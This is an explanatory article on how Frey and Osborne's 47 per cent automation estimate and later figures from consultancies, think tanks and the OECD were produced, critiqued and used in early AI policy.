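# How Consultancy and Think-Tank Automation Estimates Shaped Early AI Policy

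## What does an automation estimate measure?

An automation estimate is a figure for how much of the work people do today could be done by machines. David Ricardo wrote about machinery and unemployment in the early nineteenth century, and John Maynard Keynes returned to the subject in the 1930s, but percentage estimates are recent. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), written by an economist and a machine-learning specialist at Oxford University, set the pattern in September 2013 when it put about 47 per cent of US employment at high risk of automation by computer-controlled equipment. Over the next six years, consultancies, think tanks, central banks and international bodies published their own figures, and governments drew on them for their first reports and strategies on artificial intelligence.

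These figures estimate at least three different things: how many jobs a technology could affect, how many jobs there will be, and how much more the economy will produce. People often quoted them all as if they measured the same thing.

### Exposure, jobs and output

The 47 per cent is an estimate of exposure, the degree to which a technology could do a job's tasks or greatly speed them up. Frey and Osborne used an older and narrower version of this idea, susceptibility, meaning whether machines could technically take over a whole occupation. Using the 2010 mix of jobs, they added up the jobs in every occupation that their model placed above 0.7, their threshold for high risk. They gave the timing only as "perhaps a decade or two". They did not predict what employers would do with the technology, and wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated."

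A net jobs forecast gives the number of jobs at some date, after allowing for the jobs a technology creates and destroys. In *Tellers*, a handbook entry updated in August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of bank teller jobs will fall 13 per cent, from 339,200 in 2025 to 294,500 in 2035. Frey and Osborne had given the same occupation a 0.98 probability of being automatable. The two numbers would not have to match even if they covered the same period.

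The 13 per cent is a projected fall in the number of teller jobs, not the share of tellers who will lose theirs. The Bureau also expects about 26,800 openings for tellers each year as people retire or change occupation, so banks could in principle reach the lower total without dismissing anyone.

Some of the best-known job counts estimate gross displacement, the number of jobs displaced before any new jobs are counted. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, estimated in 2017 that automation could displace between 10 million and 800 million jobs worldwide by 2030. That range goes further than exposure because it depends on how fast employers adopt the technology. Wolters (2020), in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, a review for an MIT task force, objected that predictions like this one ignore the hiring that higher productivity can bring.

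Forecasts of extra GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year, concern output. If a bank serves more customers with the same staff, GDP rises and employment stays the same. Consultancies published these forecasts in the same years as the automation estimates, which made it easy to present a large gain in output alongside a large number of threatened jobs as though one followed from the other.

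The exposure percentage appealed partly because it was simple. Lippolis (2019), in *Making Sense of Predictions About New Technologies and Jobs in Developing Countries*, noted that a precise number makes a risk clear and is easy to pass on. Frey and Osborne's wording also gave journalists some basis for taking 47 per cent as a prediction. The two disclaimed any forecast, but they also suggested that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline, and wrote that most workers in transport, office support and production were "likely to be substituted by computer capital".

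### Occupations, tasks and O*NET

An occupation is a category that statisticians use to group jobs with similar duties. Each bank teller, for example, holds a separate job in the same occupation. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. A teller uses skill in arithmetic to perform the task of counting the cash in a drawer.

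Many of the estimates use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves. It replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which the government last revised in 1991, and its 2010 version covers 903 occupations. Labour market analysts supplied the first data, and surveys of workers and experts have kept it up to date. O*NET lists each occupation's own tasks and scores the occupation on scales shared by all occupations. On the manual dexterity scale, for example, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level, packing oranges into crates quickly requires a medium level, and performing open-heart surgery requires a high level.

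Frey and Osborne acknowledged that O*NET was not designed to measure automation, and pointed to the problems it had caused in research on offshoring. Rankings based only on its standard scores had placed lawyers and judges among the easiest workers to replace from overseas, and data entry keyers among the hardest. Every estimate made from the database therefore depends on someone's judgement about which scores matter for the question.

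The practice of analysing occupations by their tasks comes largely from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). The paper starts from what computers do, which is carry out stored instructions quickly and accurately, and defines a task as "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. A routine task in this sense can still require training, as a bookkeeper's calculations do. Reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque and driving through city traffic were nonroutine in 2003 because nobody could write down the rules by which people do them.

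They also separated manual from cognitive work, which gives four types of task. Computers replace workers in routine tasks, whether manual or cognitive. They make people more productive in nonroutine cognitive work, such as solving problems or managing others. On nonroutine manual work the economists expected little effect in either direction. The core of their model is one equation:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

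Here Q is output, R is routine labour, N is nonroutine labour, C is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1. R and C are added together because computers can replace routine labour unit for unit. Employers will therefore pay no more for routine work than a computer costs for the same work, so the routine wage falls as computers get cheaper. Employers then buy more computing, R + C grows, and an extra hour of nonroutine work produces more. If β is one half, quadrupling R + C doubles what that hour produces. Some workers move out of routine tasks in response.

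Autor and colleagues tested the model on US data for 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined from the 1970s, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. In the 1960s, before computers had spread, it was small and statistically insignificant. Changes in tasks could explain about 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. This is a problem for any estimate that treats an occupation as either fully automated or not automated at all.

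### What AI could do between 2013 and 2016

The 2003 approach assumed that a machine needs rules. Machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in many examples, weakened that assumption, and by 2013 Frey and Osborne judged that engineers understood the problems of driving and handwriting well enough to automate many of the tasks involved. Their survey gives a fair idea of what governments would have heard about. Google had announced in 2010 that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Its translation service improved by checking its output against human translations of United Nations documents. Siri, Apple's assistant, responded to spoken requests. Cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan-Kettering in New York were using IBM's Watson to suggest treatments, and a legal search program had sorted more than 570,000 documents in two days.

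The technology's limits were just as clear. Robots struggled with cluttered rooms and irregular objects, and Frey and Osborne noted that they could not reliably handle objects when a task repeated thousands of times a day varied slightly. Chat programs entered for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in imitating human conversation, had so far failed to convince the judges. Frey and Osborne expected people to keep doing work that needs complex perception and handling, creativity or social intelligence for another decade or two.

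In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. The White House published its reports on AI later that year. AI systems at the time were narrow, each built for one kind of problem, and the economic question was how many jobs a collection of them could affect.

### From feasibility to displacement

A machine that can do a task puts people out of work only if employers adopt it and then need fewer workers as a result. Bank tellers and the automated teller machine (ATM) are the standard example, though the real history is more complicated than in most accounts.

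It can be technically feasible to automate some of a job's tasks but not the whole job. ATMs took over dispensing cash and accepting deposits, which were among a bank teller's most common tasks. They did so even though, as Autor and colleagues remarked, an ATM cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation while counting out change. ATMs also could not help customers who had questions, wanted foreign currency or needed a loan.

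ATMs spread slowly. Banks began installing them in the 1970s, but the number in the United States quadrupled to about 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, according to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (2016). A business deciding whether to adopt a technology considers more than whether it works. Frontier Economics' *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Work* (2018), an evidence review for two British national academies, lists whether revenue will exceed the cost, whether the firm can reorganise around the technology, what regulators permit, and whether customers would rather deal with a person. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that their calculation left out wages, the price of machinery, regulation and public acceptance. McKinsey tried to model the delay, assuming that even a product already cheap enough to pay for itself would take between 5 and 16 years to reach half of its market.

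The teller story became famous as an argument about displacement. The economist James Bessen used it to answer people who took the 47 per cent estimate to mean that half of all jobs were about to vanish. Bessen (2015) reported in *Toil and Technology* that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them (43 per cent more in urban areas), and the remaining tellers spent more time building relationships with customers and selling financial products. MIT IDE puts the national total at about 500,000 tellers in 1980 and 550,000 in 2010, though their share of the workforce fell.

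If cities had 43 per cent more branches, with 13 tellers each instead of 20, they had about 7 per cent fewer tellers overall. New branches made up for most of the loss in the cities, and the national increase must have come partly from other places or other years. Still, the broader point holds. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, argued that journalists and even experts tend to overstate how far machines replace people because they overlook how automation raises demand for the work that remains.

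Then the number of tellers fell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for 2025 is 339,200, more than a third below the 2010 figure. The Bureau attributes the decline in branches to technological change, since people who deposit cheques by phone have less reason to visit a teller. It also expects video kiosks and more capable ATMs to reduce the number of tellers in each branch. The occupation, which scored 0.98, had grown for thirty years alongside the ATMs that were supposed to replace it, then shrank quickly once customers stopped coming in. A finance minister could not have used the score to predict whether growth or decline lay ahead.

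### Who produced the figures, and when

The estimates that mattered for early AI policy date from 2013 to about 2019. The Oxford study was followed by work from banks, consultancies such as McKinsey and PwC, think tanks such as the Brookings Institution, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. *Technology at Work* (Frey and Osborne, 2015) was a follow-up written with Citi. Andrew Haldane, chief economist of the Bank of England, produced a figure for Britain. Much of this was grey literature, meaning reports that institutions publish themselves rather than in academic journals.

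Several of these researchers reused Frey and Osborne's scores for occupations, so the list below contains fewer independent measurements than it has lines. Apart from McKinsey's count of displaced jobs, all the entries are exposure figures. Most come from Wolters's review:

- 2013: Frey and Osborne, 47 per cent of US employment at high risk.
- 2015: Brzeski and Burk, 59 per cent of jobs in Germany at high risk.
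- 2015: Haldane and other economists, about a third of jobs in the United Kingdom, Finland and Sweden.
- 2016: Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn for the OECD, 9 per cent of jobs across the member countries they studied.
- 2017: McKinsey Global Institute, 10 million to 800 million jobs displaced worldwide by 2030.
- 2018: Frontier Economics, 10 to 30 per cent of UK jobs, the range across earlier studies.
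- 2019: Brookings Institution, 25 per cent of US employment, or 36 million jobs, highly exposed.

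## How did Frey and Osborne reach 47 per cent, and does the method hold up?

The 47 per cent figure rests on yes-or-no judgements about 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne made these judgements with a group of colleagues, fitted a statistical model to reproduce them, used the model to score 702 occupations, and applied their 0.7 threshold to the scores. The steps and the result were the same when they published the study in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* three years after the working paper.

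### Seventy labels

Frey and Osborne started from O*NET's list of occupations and merged those that the government's employment statistics treat as one, such as accountants and auditors. They dropped catch-all titles for which O*NET has no data. That left 702 occupations covering 138.44 million jobs, or 97 per cent of US employment.

For 70 of these, they read the O*NET job description and task list and decided whether the tasks could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data" for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to perform them. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought machines could do every task. They tried to allow for employers simplifying the work first, as the warehouse robot firm Kiva Systems had done by putting bar codes on the floor so that its robots always knew where they were. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident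 about.

Thirty-seven occupations got a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, dishwashers, loan officers and technical writers. Another 33 got a 0, including surgeons, plumbers, hairdressers, economists, and hunters and trappers.

Some later papers credit these labels to 70 experts, apparently by mistake, since 70 is the number of occupations labelled. Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, wrote that Frey and Osborne had worked with "70 machine learning experts", and Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, cited them for the same figure. In 2013 Frey and Osborne wrote that "together with a group of ML researchers, we subjectively hand-labelled 70 occupations", but did not give the size of the group. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, describes a small group of economists and machine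 learning researchers. The labelling drew on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. Frey and Osborne thanked fifteen people by name for suggestions, including the economist Claudia Goldin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but did not record who judged which job or how the group settled disagreements. The labels are best described as the work of Frey and Osborne and an unnamed, probably small, group.

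### Nine scores and a classifier

To get from 70 occupations to 702, Frey and Osborne needed a theory of what makes a job hard to automate. They kept the equation that Autor and colleagues had used in 2003 but changed its categories of labour. Routine labour became any labour that machines could replace, routine or not, and nonroutine labour became work that involves one of three "bottlenecks": perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They argued that, given enough data, it was "largely already technologically possible to automate almost any task" outside the bottlenecks.

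They then picked nine O*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks. Eight measure the level of an ability, skill, activity or kind of knowledge that a job requires, and the ninth measures how often people work in cramped or awkward positions. The table shows the average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the occupations that the model later rated low-risk and high-risk.

| Bottleneck | O*NET variable | Low-risk average | High-risk average |
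|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | 36 | 40 |
| Perception and manipulation | Manual dexterity | 22 | 36 |
| Perception and manipulation | Cramped work space | 19 | 31 |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | 51 | 32 |
| Creative intelligence | Fine arts | 12 | 1.3 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 37 |
| Social intelligence | Negotiation | 44 | 30 |
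| Social intelligence | Persuasion | 48 | 32 |
| Social intelligence | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 34 |

The model that links these scores to the labels is a Gaussian process classifier. Picture each occupation as a point whose position depends on its nine scores. The model attaches to each point a hidden number, f, a kind of raw automatability, and converts it into a probability with the logistic function:

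P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

When f is 0, the probability is one half. An f of about 0.85 gives 0.7, the threshold for high risk, and the bank teller's probability of 0.98 corresponds to an f of about 3.9.

Ordinary logistic regression would make f a weighted sum of the nine scores, so an extra point of originality would always push the answer the same way. A Gaussian process instead assumes that occupations with similar scores have similar values of f, and it estimates f for a new occupation mainly from the labelled occupations nearby. As a result, it can capture a variable that matters only when another is high, which a weighted sum cannot. Far from any labelled occupation, the estimated probability drifts back to one half.

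Frey and Osborne tested the model by fitting it to half of the 70 labelled occupations and comparing its predictions for the other 35 with their labels. They repeated this for 100 random splits. Their main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model ranks a random occupation labelled 1 above a random one labelled 0. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The version they chose scored 0.894, a close variant 0.893 and the linear model 0.827. Walsh adds that the classifier correctly classified 81 per cent of the occupations labelled 1 and 94 per cent of those labelled 0. That works out at 30 of the 37 and 31 of the 33.

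Frey and Osborne called this accurate classification, and it shows that their judgements followed a pattern the nine scores can capture. But the test compared the model with their own labels, and no list existed of occupations that machines had actually taken over. The test was also easier than classifying the other 632 occupations, because they had chosen the 70 as clear cases and felt less sure about the rest.

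Some of the apparent confirmation was circular. Frey and Osborne described their predictions as "strikingly in line" with trends in office work, citing the high risk predicted for paralegals and the low risk predicted for lawyers. But both occupations were in the training set, where the two researchers had already labelled paralegals 1 (automatable) and lawyers 0 (not automatable).

The model could also overrule a label, because Frey and Osborne treated the labels as noisy evidence and scored all 702 occupations, including the original 70. Replying to critics in *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) singled out waiters, whom the group had labelled as not automatable but the model rated automatable. They considered the model vindicated when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. One chain shows that some restaurants can do without waiters, but it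 is much weaker evidence that machines can do everything a waiter does, which was the test for a label of 1.

### From scores to a percentage

Most of the 702 probabilities landed near 0 or near 1. Frey and Osborne drew lines at 0.3 and 0.7 and looked up how many people each occupation employed in 2010. Occupations above 0.7 held 47 per cent of the jobs, about 65 million. Those between the two lines held 19 per cent, and those below 0.3 held 33 per cent. Moving an occupation from 0.69 to 0.71 would add all its jobs to the high-risk total.

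Frey and Osborne took the gap in the middle to mean that automation would come in two waves. Transport, office and production jobs would go first. Progress would then slow on a "technological plateau" until engineers had solved the harder problems of dexterity, and then those of creativity and social skill.

Frey and Osborne's horizon of "perhaps a decade or two" came from their judgement about how long the bottlenecks would last. The model does not produce a date, and the labelling question was about equipment that existed at the time. They left out costs, regulation and public acceptance, and they warned that technology forecasts can go wrong, citing Marvin Minsky's claim in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. They also noted that they had estimated only full automation. If machines took over half of a job's tasks, their method would not count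 the change.

### Would other experts have chosen the same labels?

In January and February 2017 Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney, asked much larger groups which of the same 70 occupations were likely to be at risk of automation in the next two decades. He surveyed 200 researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics researchers, and 473 readers of an article about poker-playing software on the news site The Conversation. The Oxford group had marked 37 occupations as at risk. On average the robotics researchers marked 29.0, the AI researchers 31.1 and the readers 36.5.

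The general public agreed with the Oxford total, but the specialists were more cautious. They marked between 16 and 22 per cent fewer occupations, even though the survey allowed for twenty years of progress and the Oxford question, taken literally, allowed for none. In a later chapter, *More than programming?*, Walsh (2023) argued that about half of all jobs came out at risk largely because more than half of the training labels were "at risk". If the total fell in proportion to the specialists' labels, 47 per cent would become something between 37 and 40 per cent. That is only a rule of thumb, because Walsh did not refit the model and the effect depends on which occupations are relabelled. Relabelling cashiers would change the total far more than relabelling motorboat operators, who were also labelled 1.

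Within each group, the standard deviation was 10 or 11 occupations, so two AI researchers picked at random would typically differ by about ten on a list of 70. That much disagreement means the choice of participants at one Oxford workshop could have shifted the headline figure by several percentage points in either direction.

Coelli and Borland (2019), two economists at the University of Melbourne, criticised the labels in more detail in *Behind the headline number*. Their leading example is accountants and auditors, labelled 1. O*NET lists 17 tasks for the occupation, including interviewing workers to check that a firm has recorded its transactions properly, conferring with company officials and recommending changes in operations. Under the rule that machines must be able to do every task, a single task that machines couldn't do should have made the label 0. Language models can now do much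 of the interpreting, but the label referred to the technology of 2013.

Coelli and Borland also objected to the phrase "conditional on the availability of big data" because it amounted to an instruction to ignore the work of gathering information, a large part of many office jobs. Thirteen of the occupations labelled 1, including credit analysts and market researchers, are in the nonroutine cognitive group, and twelve of those score average or above on O*NET's measures of getting information.

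They also suspected that technologists overrate what technology will do, as surgeons have been found to overrate their own treatments. Walsh's survey counts against that explanation, since the AI and robotics researchers expected less automation than general news readers did. The accountant label seems to come more from reading job descriptions quickly than from professional bias.

Frey and Osborne acknowledged that subjective judgements are hard to replicate and can lead researchers to rig the data unintentionally. To guard against this, they labelled only the clear cases and relied on the O*NET scores to correct mistakes. The scores can correct an isolated error, as Frey and Osborne believed they had with waiters. They cannot correct a mistake that runs through many labels in the same direction, because the model will learn it as part of the pattern. This is a weakness in the 47 per cent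 estimate itself, since the labels are its only information about automation.

### Dexterity as a risk factor

A bottleneck should lower the probability of automation. Creativity and social intelligence do, as the table above shows, but the pattern is reversed for perception and manipulation. High-risk occupations require more manual dexterity and more cramped work than low-risk ones.

Coelli and Borland found no significant link between the three dexterity variables and the labels of the 70 labelled occupations, but a strong positive link between those variables and the model's predictions. An occupation with a predicted probability of 1 scored about one point higher on manual dexterity, on O*NET's scale of 0 to 7, than an occupation with a probability of 0. When they replaced the Gaussian process with two versions of ordinary logistic regression, the dexterity variables were still not barriers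 to automation. This suggested that the labels were the cause, though the positive link was weaker with their models and they could not explain the whole difference.

The likely explanation is that jobs that need nimble hands tend to score low on persuasion and originality, two variables the model relied on. Frey and Osborne took the high dexterity scores in their medium-risk group as evidence for the plateau, but two of the three dexterity scores are even higher in the high-risk group.

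The word "bottleneck" implies that one hard task is enough to stop a machine from doing a job. If so, a high score on any one of the nine variables should be enough to protect the job. Coelli and Borland doubted that the classifier could represent such a rule. With only 70 examples, the classifier would have had little data to learn it from.

In practice, the model mostly sorted occupations by how much creativity and social skill they involve. Many of the low-paid manual and service jobs it rated as likely to be automated involve handling irregular objects in untidy places, which Frey and Osborne themselves expected to remain difficult for robots for another decade or two. If they were right about that, the 47 per cent is probably too high. Coelli and Borland also judged the probabilities to be biased upwards, but did not produce a corrected total.

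### The cut-off and the shape of the model

The choice of 0.7 as the threshold for high risk matters more than its place in the paper suggests. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of US jobs at high risk for a range of thresholds, first with the published probabilities and then with probabilities from their own two logistic models. At 0.7, the published probabilities give 48.2 per cent instead of 47 because Coelli and Borland counted only employees.

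| Threshold | Frey and Osborne's scores | Linear logistic model | Non-linear logistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.65 | 52.9% | 54.8% | 56.2% |
| 0.70 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.80 | 42.6% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| 0.90 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

A cut-off of 0.65 would have classed more than half of American jobs as at risk, and a cut-off of 0.9 less than a third. Coelli and Borland call any cut-off "necessarily arbitrary", and Frey and Osborne give no argument for choosing 0.7 over nearby values. The last two columns show that the Gaussian process did not inflate the total at 0.7, since simpler models fitted to the same labels gave 54 or 55 per cent.

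All three columns come from models fitted to yes-or-no labels, and that choice matters more than the threshold. Stephany and Lorenz tested this choice in Austria. Around the turn of 2018, they surveyed 21 specialists in machine learning and AI and 14 people from Austrian companies about the country's 100 most common professions. They asked whether algorithms or mobile robots would take over a significant part of each profession's characteristic tasks within ten years.

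They coded the answers in two ways. In the binary version they kept only the 45 professions on which at least three quarters of the experts agreed, and coded each as 1 or 0. Cashiers, where 90 per cent of the experts had said yes, became 1, waiters, at 18 per cent, became 0, and accountants, at 63 per cent, dropped out. In the fractional version they kept every profession and used the share of experts who had said yes, so accountants entered as 0.63. They matched both sets of answers with data on individual workers from the OECD's survey of adult skills, and predicted a probability for each of about 4,400 workers in Austria and Germany.

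The binary model produced two humps, one near 0 and one near 1, with many workers above 0.7. The fractional model produced a single bell-shaped hump with few workers above 0.7. The ranking of broad occupational groups stayed almost the same. Stephany and Lorenz concluded that the choice of model, more than any difference in tasks between workers, explains why some researchers find about half of jobs at high risk and others, such as Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn with their 9 per cent, find around a tenth.

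They asked about jobs changing, which is milder than jobs disappearing, and their panel had only 35 people, so their percentages are not a competing estimate. The experiment does show convincingly that the form of the model can determine the size of the high-risk group.

Osborne and Frey had already defended the two humps in 2018. Most occupations scored near 0 or 1, they wrote, because the model was confident, and its success in predicting hidden labels justified that confidence. They compared its AUC with that of a newer OECD study, which had put 14 per cent of jobs at high risk, and found their own model substantially more accurate. But the AUC depends only on ranking. Moving every probability towards the middle while keeping the occupations in the same order would leave the AUC unchanged, yet the share above 0.7 could fall to almost nothing. The other measure in the 2013 paper, the log-likelihood,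 does respond to the size of the probabilities, and the chosen model also beat the linear one on that measure (−163.3 against −205.0). This shows that it was the better of the two models, but not that 98 out of 100 occupations scored at 0.98 are automatable.

Coelli and Borland reached a similar view of the two waves. A logistic model fitted to labels split almost evenly between 0 and 1 tends to cluster its predictions near both ends, whatever the technology. The plateau between the waves is probably a statistical artefact, and the 47 per cent figure depends on the same clustering.

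### Single occupations and their tasks

A worker learns very little from an 87 per cent score about which parts of the job a machine could do. Brandes and Wattenhofer, of ETH Zurich, tried to find out by working backwards from the published probabilities. They estimated the share of each job that each O*NET task takes up, then solved for task probabilities that average to the job's score and are similar for similar tasks in different jobs.

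Some of the results are strange. Frey and Osborne had labelled judges 0, and the model put them at 40 per cent. Among judges' tasks, writing decisions on cases came out as fully automatable, settling disputes between attorneys as not automatable at all, and performing weddings as 39 per cent automatable. This is partly because the exercise treats the probability that machines can do a whole job as an average over the job's tasks. These are different quantities, and the original method gives no reason to expect one to break down into the other.

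Their second step is more useful. For each job they removed its own score and rebuilt it from similar tasks in other jobs. More than half of the rebuilt scores came within 20 percentage points of the original. A few were far off:

- Compensation and benefits managers fell from 96 per cent to 9.1 per cent.
- Supervisors of production workers rose from 1.6 per cent to 83 per cent.
- Chemists rose from 10 per cent to 42 per cent.

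The original scores also put software developers at 4 per cent and computer programmers at 48 per cent, though the two jobs share many tasks.

Brandes and Wattenhofer started from the scores they were checking, so their test measures consistency and cannot show which number is right. After reading through the tasks, they preferred their own figure for the benefits managers and thought the right figure for the supervisors lay between the two. Errors like these partly cancel in a total over 702 occupations, but not for a worker who looks up one job. That worker also cannot tell how uncertain a score is when it is given only as a number with two or three significant figures.

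Coelli and Borland asked whether the scores added anything to the older distinction between routine and nonroutine work. The high-risk group included 81 per cent of jobs in routine cognitive occupations, which are mostly office and sales work, but 12 per cent of jobs in nonroutine cognitive occupations. On their own, the scores had a significant negative link with employment growth by occupation between 2013 and 2018. Once Coelli and Borland controlled for the routine and manual categories, the estimated effect shrank from −6.59 to −2.69 and was no longer significant. Five years is a short test of a claim about a decade or two, but the result weakens Frey and Osborne's case that existing frameworks were inadequate and that machine learning called for a new one.

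### Potential scope and its popular reading

In April 2018 Osborne and Frey published a reply that mainly addressed a different complaint, that the study had predicted mass unemployment. They wrote that it "wasn't even a prediction". They had estimated the potential scope of automation and given no timeline. More than 40 per cent of American workers were in agriculture in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent are now, so a careful observer in 1900 might have reached a similar figure.

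Frey and Osborne are right that the 47 per cent is not a forecast of job losses, and the original text supports them. Walsh, who is critical of the study's labels, agrees that someone who accepts all its assumptions still cannot conclude that half of all workers will lose their jobs. Computers fly passenger planes for most of the journey, but airlines still employ pilots because passengers want them there. Working hours may also continue to fall. These criticisms undermine the popular reading of the 47 per cent but not the figure itself. Academics as well as newspapers misread it. In a paper about the method, Stephany and Lorenz summarised the finding as half of US employment being automated within 20 years.

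Frey and Osborne are partly to blame for that, because they wrote that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline. The comparison with farming also proves less than they wanted. It makes 47 per cent believable over a century, but they had written of a decade or two.

Frey and Osborne had a stronger answer to the criticism that people in the same occupation do different work. They argued that a taxi driver's job is much the same from one company to another, and that where tasks do vary, employers have a reason to standardise them once a machine is available. Farm labourers in 1900 worked differently depending on soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in rich countries adopted the tractor. This criticism may lower the estimate somewhat, but it seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between 47 and 9 per cent, and Coelli and Borland did not think it did.

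Osborne and Frey's defence that they estimated only "potential scope" does not answer the problems with the labels, the dexterity variables, the cut-off and the binary model, because all of those affect the estimate of scope. They wrote their reply before the Melbourne and Austrian papers appeared, so it could not address them. The method supports a looser claim than the famous one. In 2013 two researchers and some colleagues judged that machines could do all the work in 37 of 70 familiar occupations, and jobs resembling those 37 employed between a third and two thirds of American workers, depending on the cut-off.

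Lippolis went further and concluded that more attempts to quantify exposure hold "little promise". That seems too harsh on the ranking of occupations, which held up better than the percentage. Austrian experts who had no part in the Oxford workshop also put cashiers and drivers near the top of their list and childcare workers and hairdressers near the bottom.

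## Why did other institutions get such different figures?

Suppose that 100 people work in three occupations, and that everyone agrees how much of each person's work a machine could do.

| Workers | Share of their tasks that machines could do |
|---|---|
| 20 clerks who process forms | 90% |
| 20 clerks who also deal with customers | 60% |
| 30 drivers | 50% |
| 30 nurses | 20% |

An analyst might call a job high-risk if machines could do at least 70 per cent of it. If she scores whole occupations, all 40 clerks count because they average 75 per cent, and her headline figure is 40 per cent of workers. If she scores each worker separately, only the form-processing clerks count and the figure is 20 per cent. If she drops the threshold and adds up the automatable working time, the figure is 51 per cent.

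Published figures for the United States differ even more. Frey and Osborne put 47 per cent of jobs at high risk, the consultancy PwC 38 per cent, and two teams of economists working for the OECD 9 and 10 per cent. Part of the spread comes from counting different units, and much of the rest from less visible statistical choices. Most of the reports took their judgements about what machines could do from the same 70 Oxford labels.

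### The Oxford scores in other countries

The quickest way to produce a national figure was to take Frey and Osborne's score for each occupation and look up how many people in the country worked in it. Deloitte worked with Frey and Osborne to do this for the UK. *Agiletown* (2014), Deloitte's report on London's economy, put 35 per cent of UK jobs and 30 per cent of London jobs at high risk of automation over the next two decades. A project member wrote for the Centre for London, a think tank, that the team had assessed 369 types of job. Deloitte wrote in a summary, published in Future of Work Hub's *Advances in technology* (2014), that the method followed Frey and Osborne's 2013 study of American jobs.

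Deloitte also surveyed 100 London organisations and found that 73 per cent planned to take on more staff within five years. It expected new jobs to outweigh the losses, and it gave a firmer time horizon than the original "perhaps a decade or two".

Jeremy Bowles did the same exercise for the Brussels think tank Bruegel in 2014 and got between 45 and more than 60 per cent of jobs, depending on the European country, with the highest shares in the south. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) pointed out that this approach assumes a clerk in Lisbon does the same work as a clerk in Chicago. Estimates for different countries can then differ only because of their mix of occupations. American occupation codes also rarely match European ones exactly, so researchers have to decide which score goes with which job.

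Those decisions can change the total considerably. Brzeski and Burk got 59 per cent for Germany from the Oxford scores. Economists at the ZEW research institute in Mannheim applied the same method for the German labour ministry and got 42 per cent, according to Philipp Frey's *Visions of Automation* (2021). (Frey is a technology researcher in Karlsruhe, not the Oxford economist.) Both teams started from the same scores, so the 17-point gap probably comes from the matching and the employment data.

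### How the Bank of England reached 15 million

Andrew Haldane gave the Bank of England's figure in *Labour's share*, a speech to the Trades Union Congress in November 2015 (Haldane, 2015). He described two calculations that started from the Oxford method. The first sorted jobs into three bands, with cut-offs at 33 and 66 per cent instead of 30 and 70. Roughly a third of UK jobs fell into each band.

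In the second calculation, the Bank multiplied each occupation's probability of automation by the number of people in it and added up the results. An occupation with 100,000 workers and a probability of 0.4 contributed 40,000 jobs to the total. This produced the famous estimate of up to 15 million jobs in the UK and 80 million in the United States.

Full Fact's *Robots and the future of your job* (2016) noted that 15 million was just under half of all UK jobs. A third would have been about 10 million, and the Bank could have taken either number from the same scores. The 15 million figure includes many jobs from the middle and bottom bands. Frey and Osborne had counted 65 million high-risk jobs in the United States.

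Multiplying by probabilities avoids an arbitrary threshold, but the result is a sensible average only if the probabilities are accurate, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that. Mid-range probabilities are a particular problem because the Oxford model's estimates drift towards one half for unfamiliar occupations. The Bank's sum therefore counts about half the jobs in such an occupation as automatable, even though the model has almost no information about it. Haldane called the result a "broad brush estimate" and said that projections like these might prove far too pessimistic.

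### From occupations to individual workers

Arntz and her two co-authors, all from ZEW, got 9 per cent. They wanted to avoid assuming that everyone in an occupation does the same work, so they used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), in which workers report what they do at work. They still relied on Frey and Osborne's scores to measure what machines could do.

The American part of the survey recorded each person's occupation only in broad groups, so several Oxford scores could apply to the same worker. The team gave each worker all the possible scores and fitted a model of the form

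y_ij = Σ β_n x_in + ε_ij

Here y_ij is the j-th possible score for worker i, x_in is the worker's n-th characteristic, β_n is the effect of that characteristic, and ε_ij is the error. The characteristics were mostly tasks, but also included education, income, sex, skills and firm size. The model predicted one score for each worker. The team then gave more weight to the possible scores closest to that prediction, fitted the model again, and repeated this until the weights stopped changing. They then applied the effects estimated for American workers to workers in the 20 other countries.

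*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* counted workers as at high risk if their predicted automatability was 70 per cent or more. These workers made up 9 per cent of the total both in the United States and on average across the 21 countries, ranging from 6 per cent in Korea and Estonia to 12 per cent in Austria and Germany.

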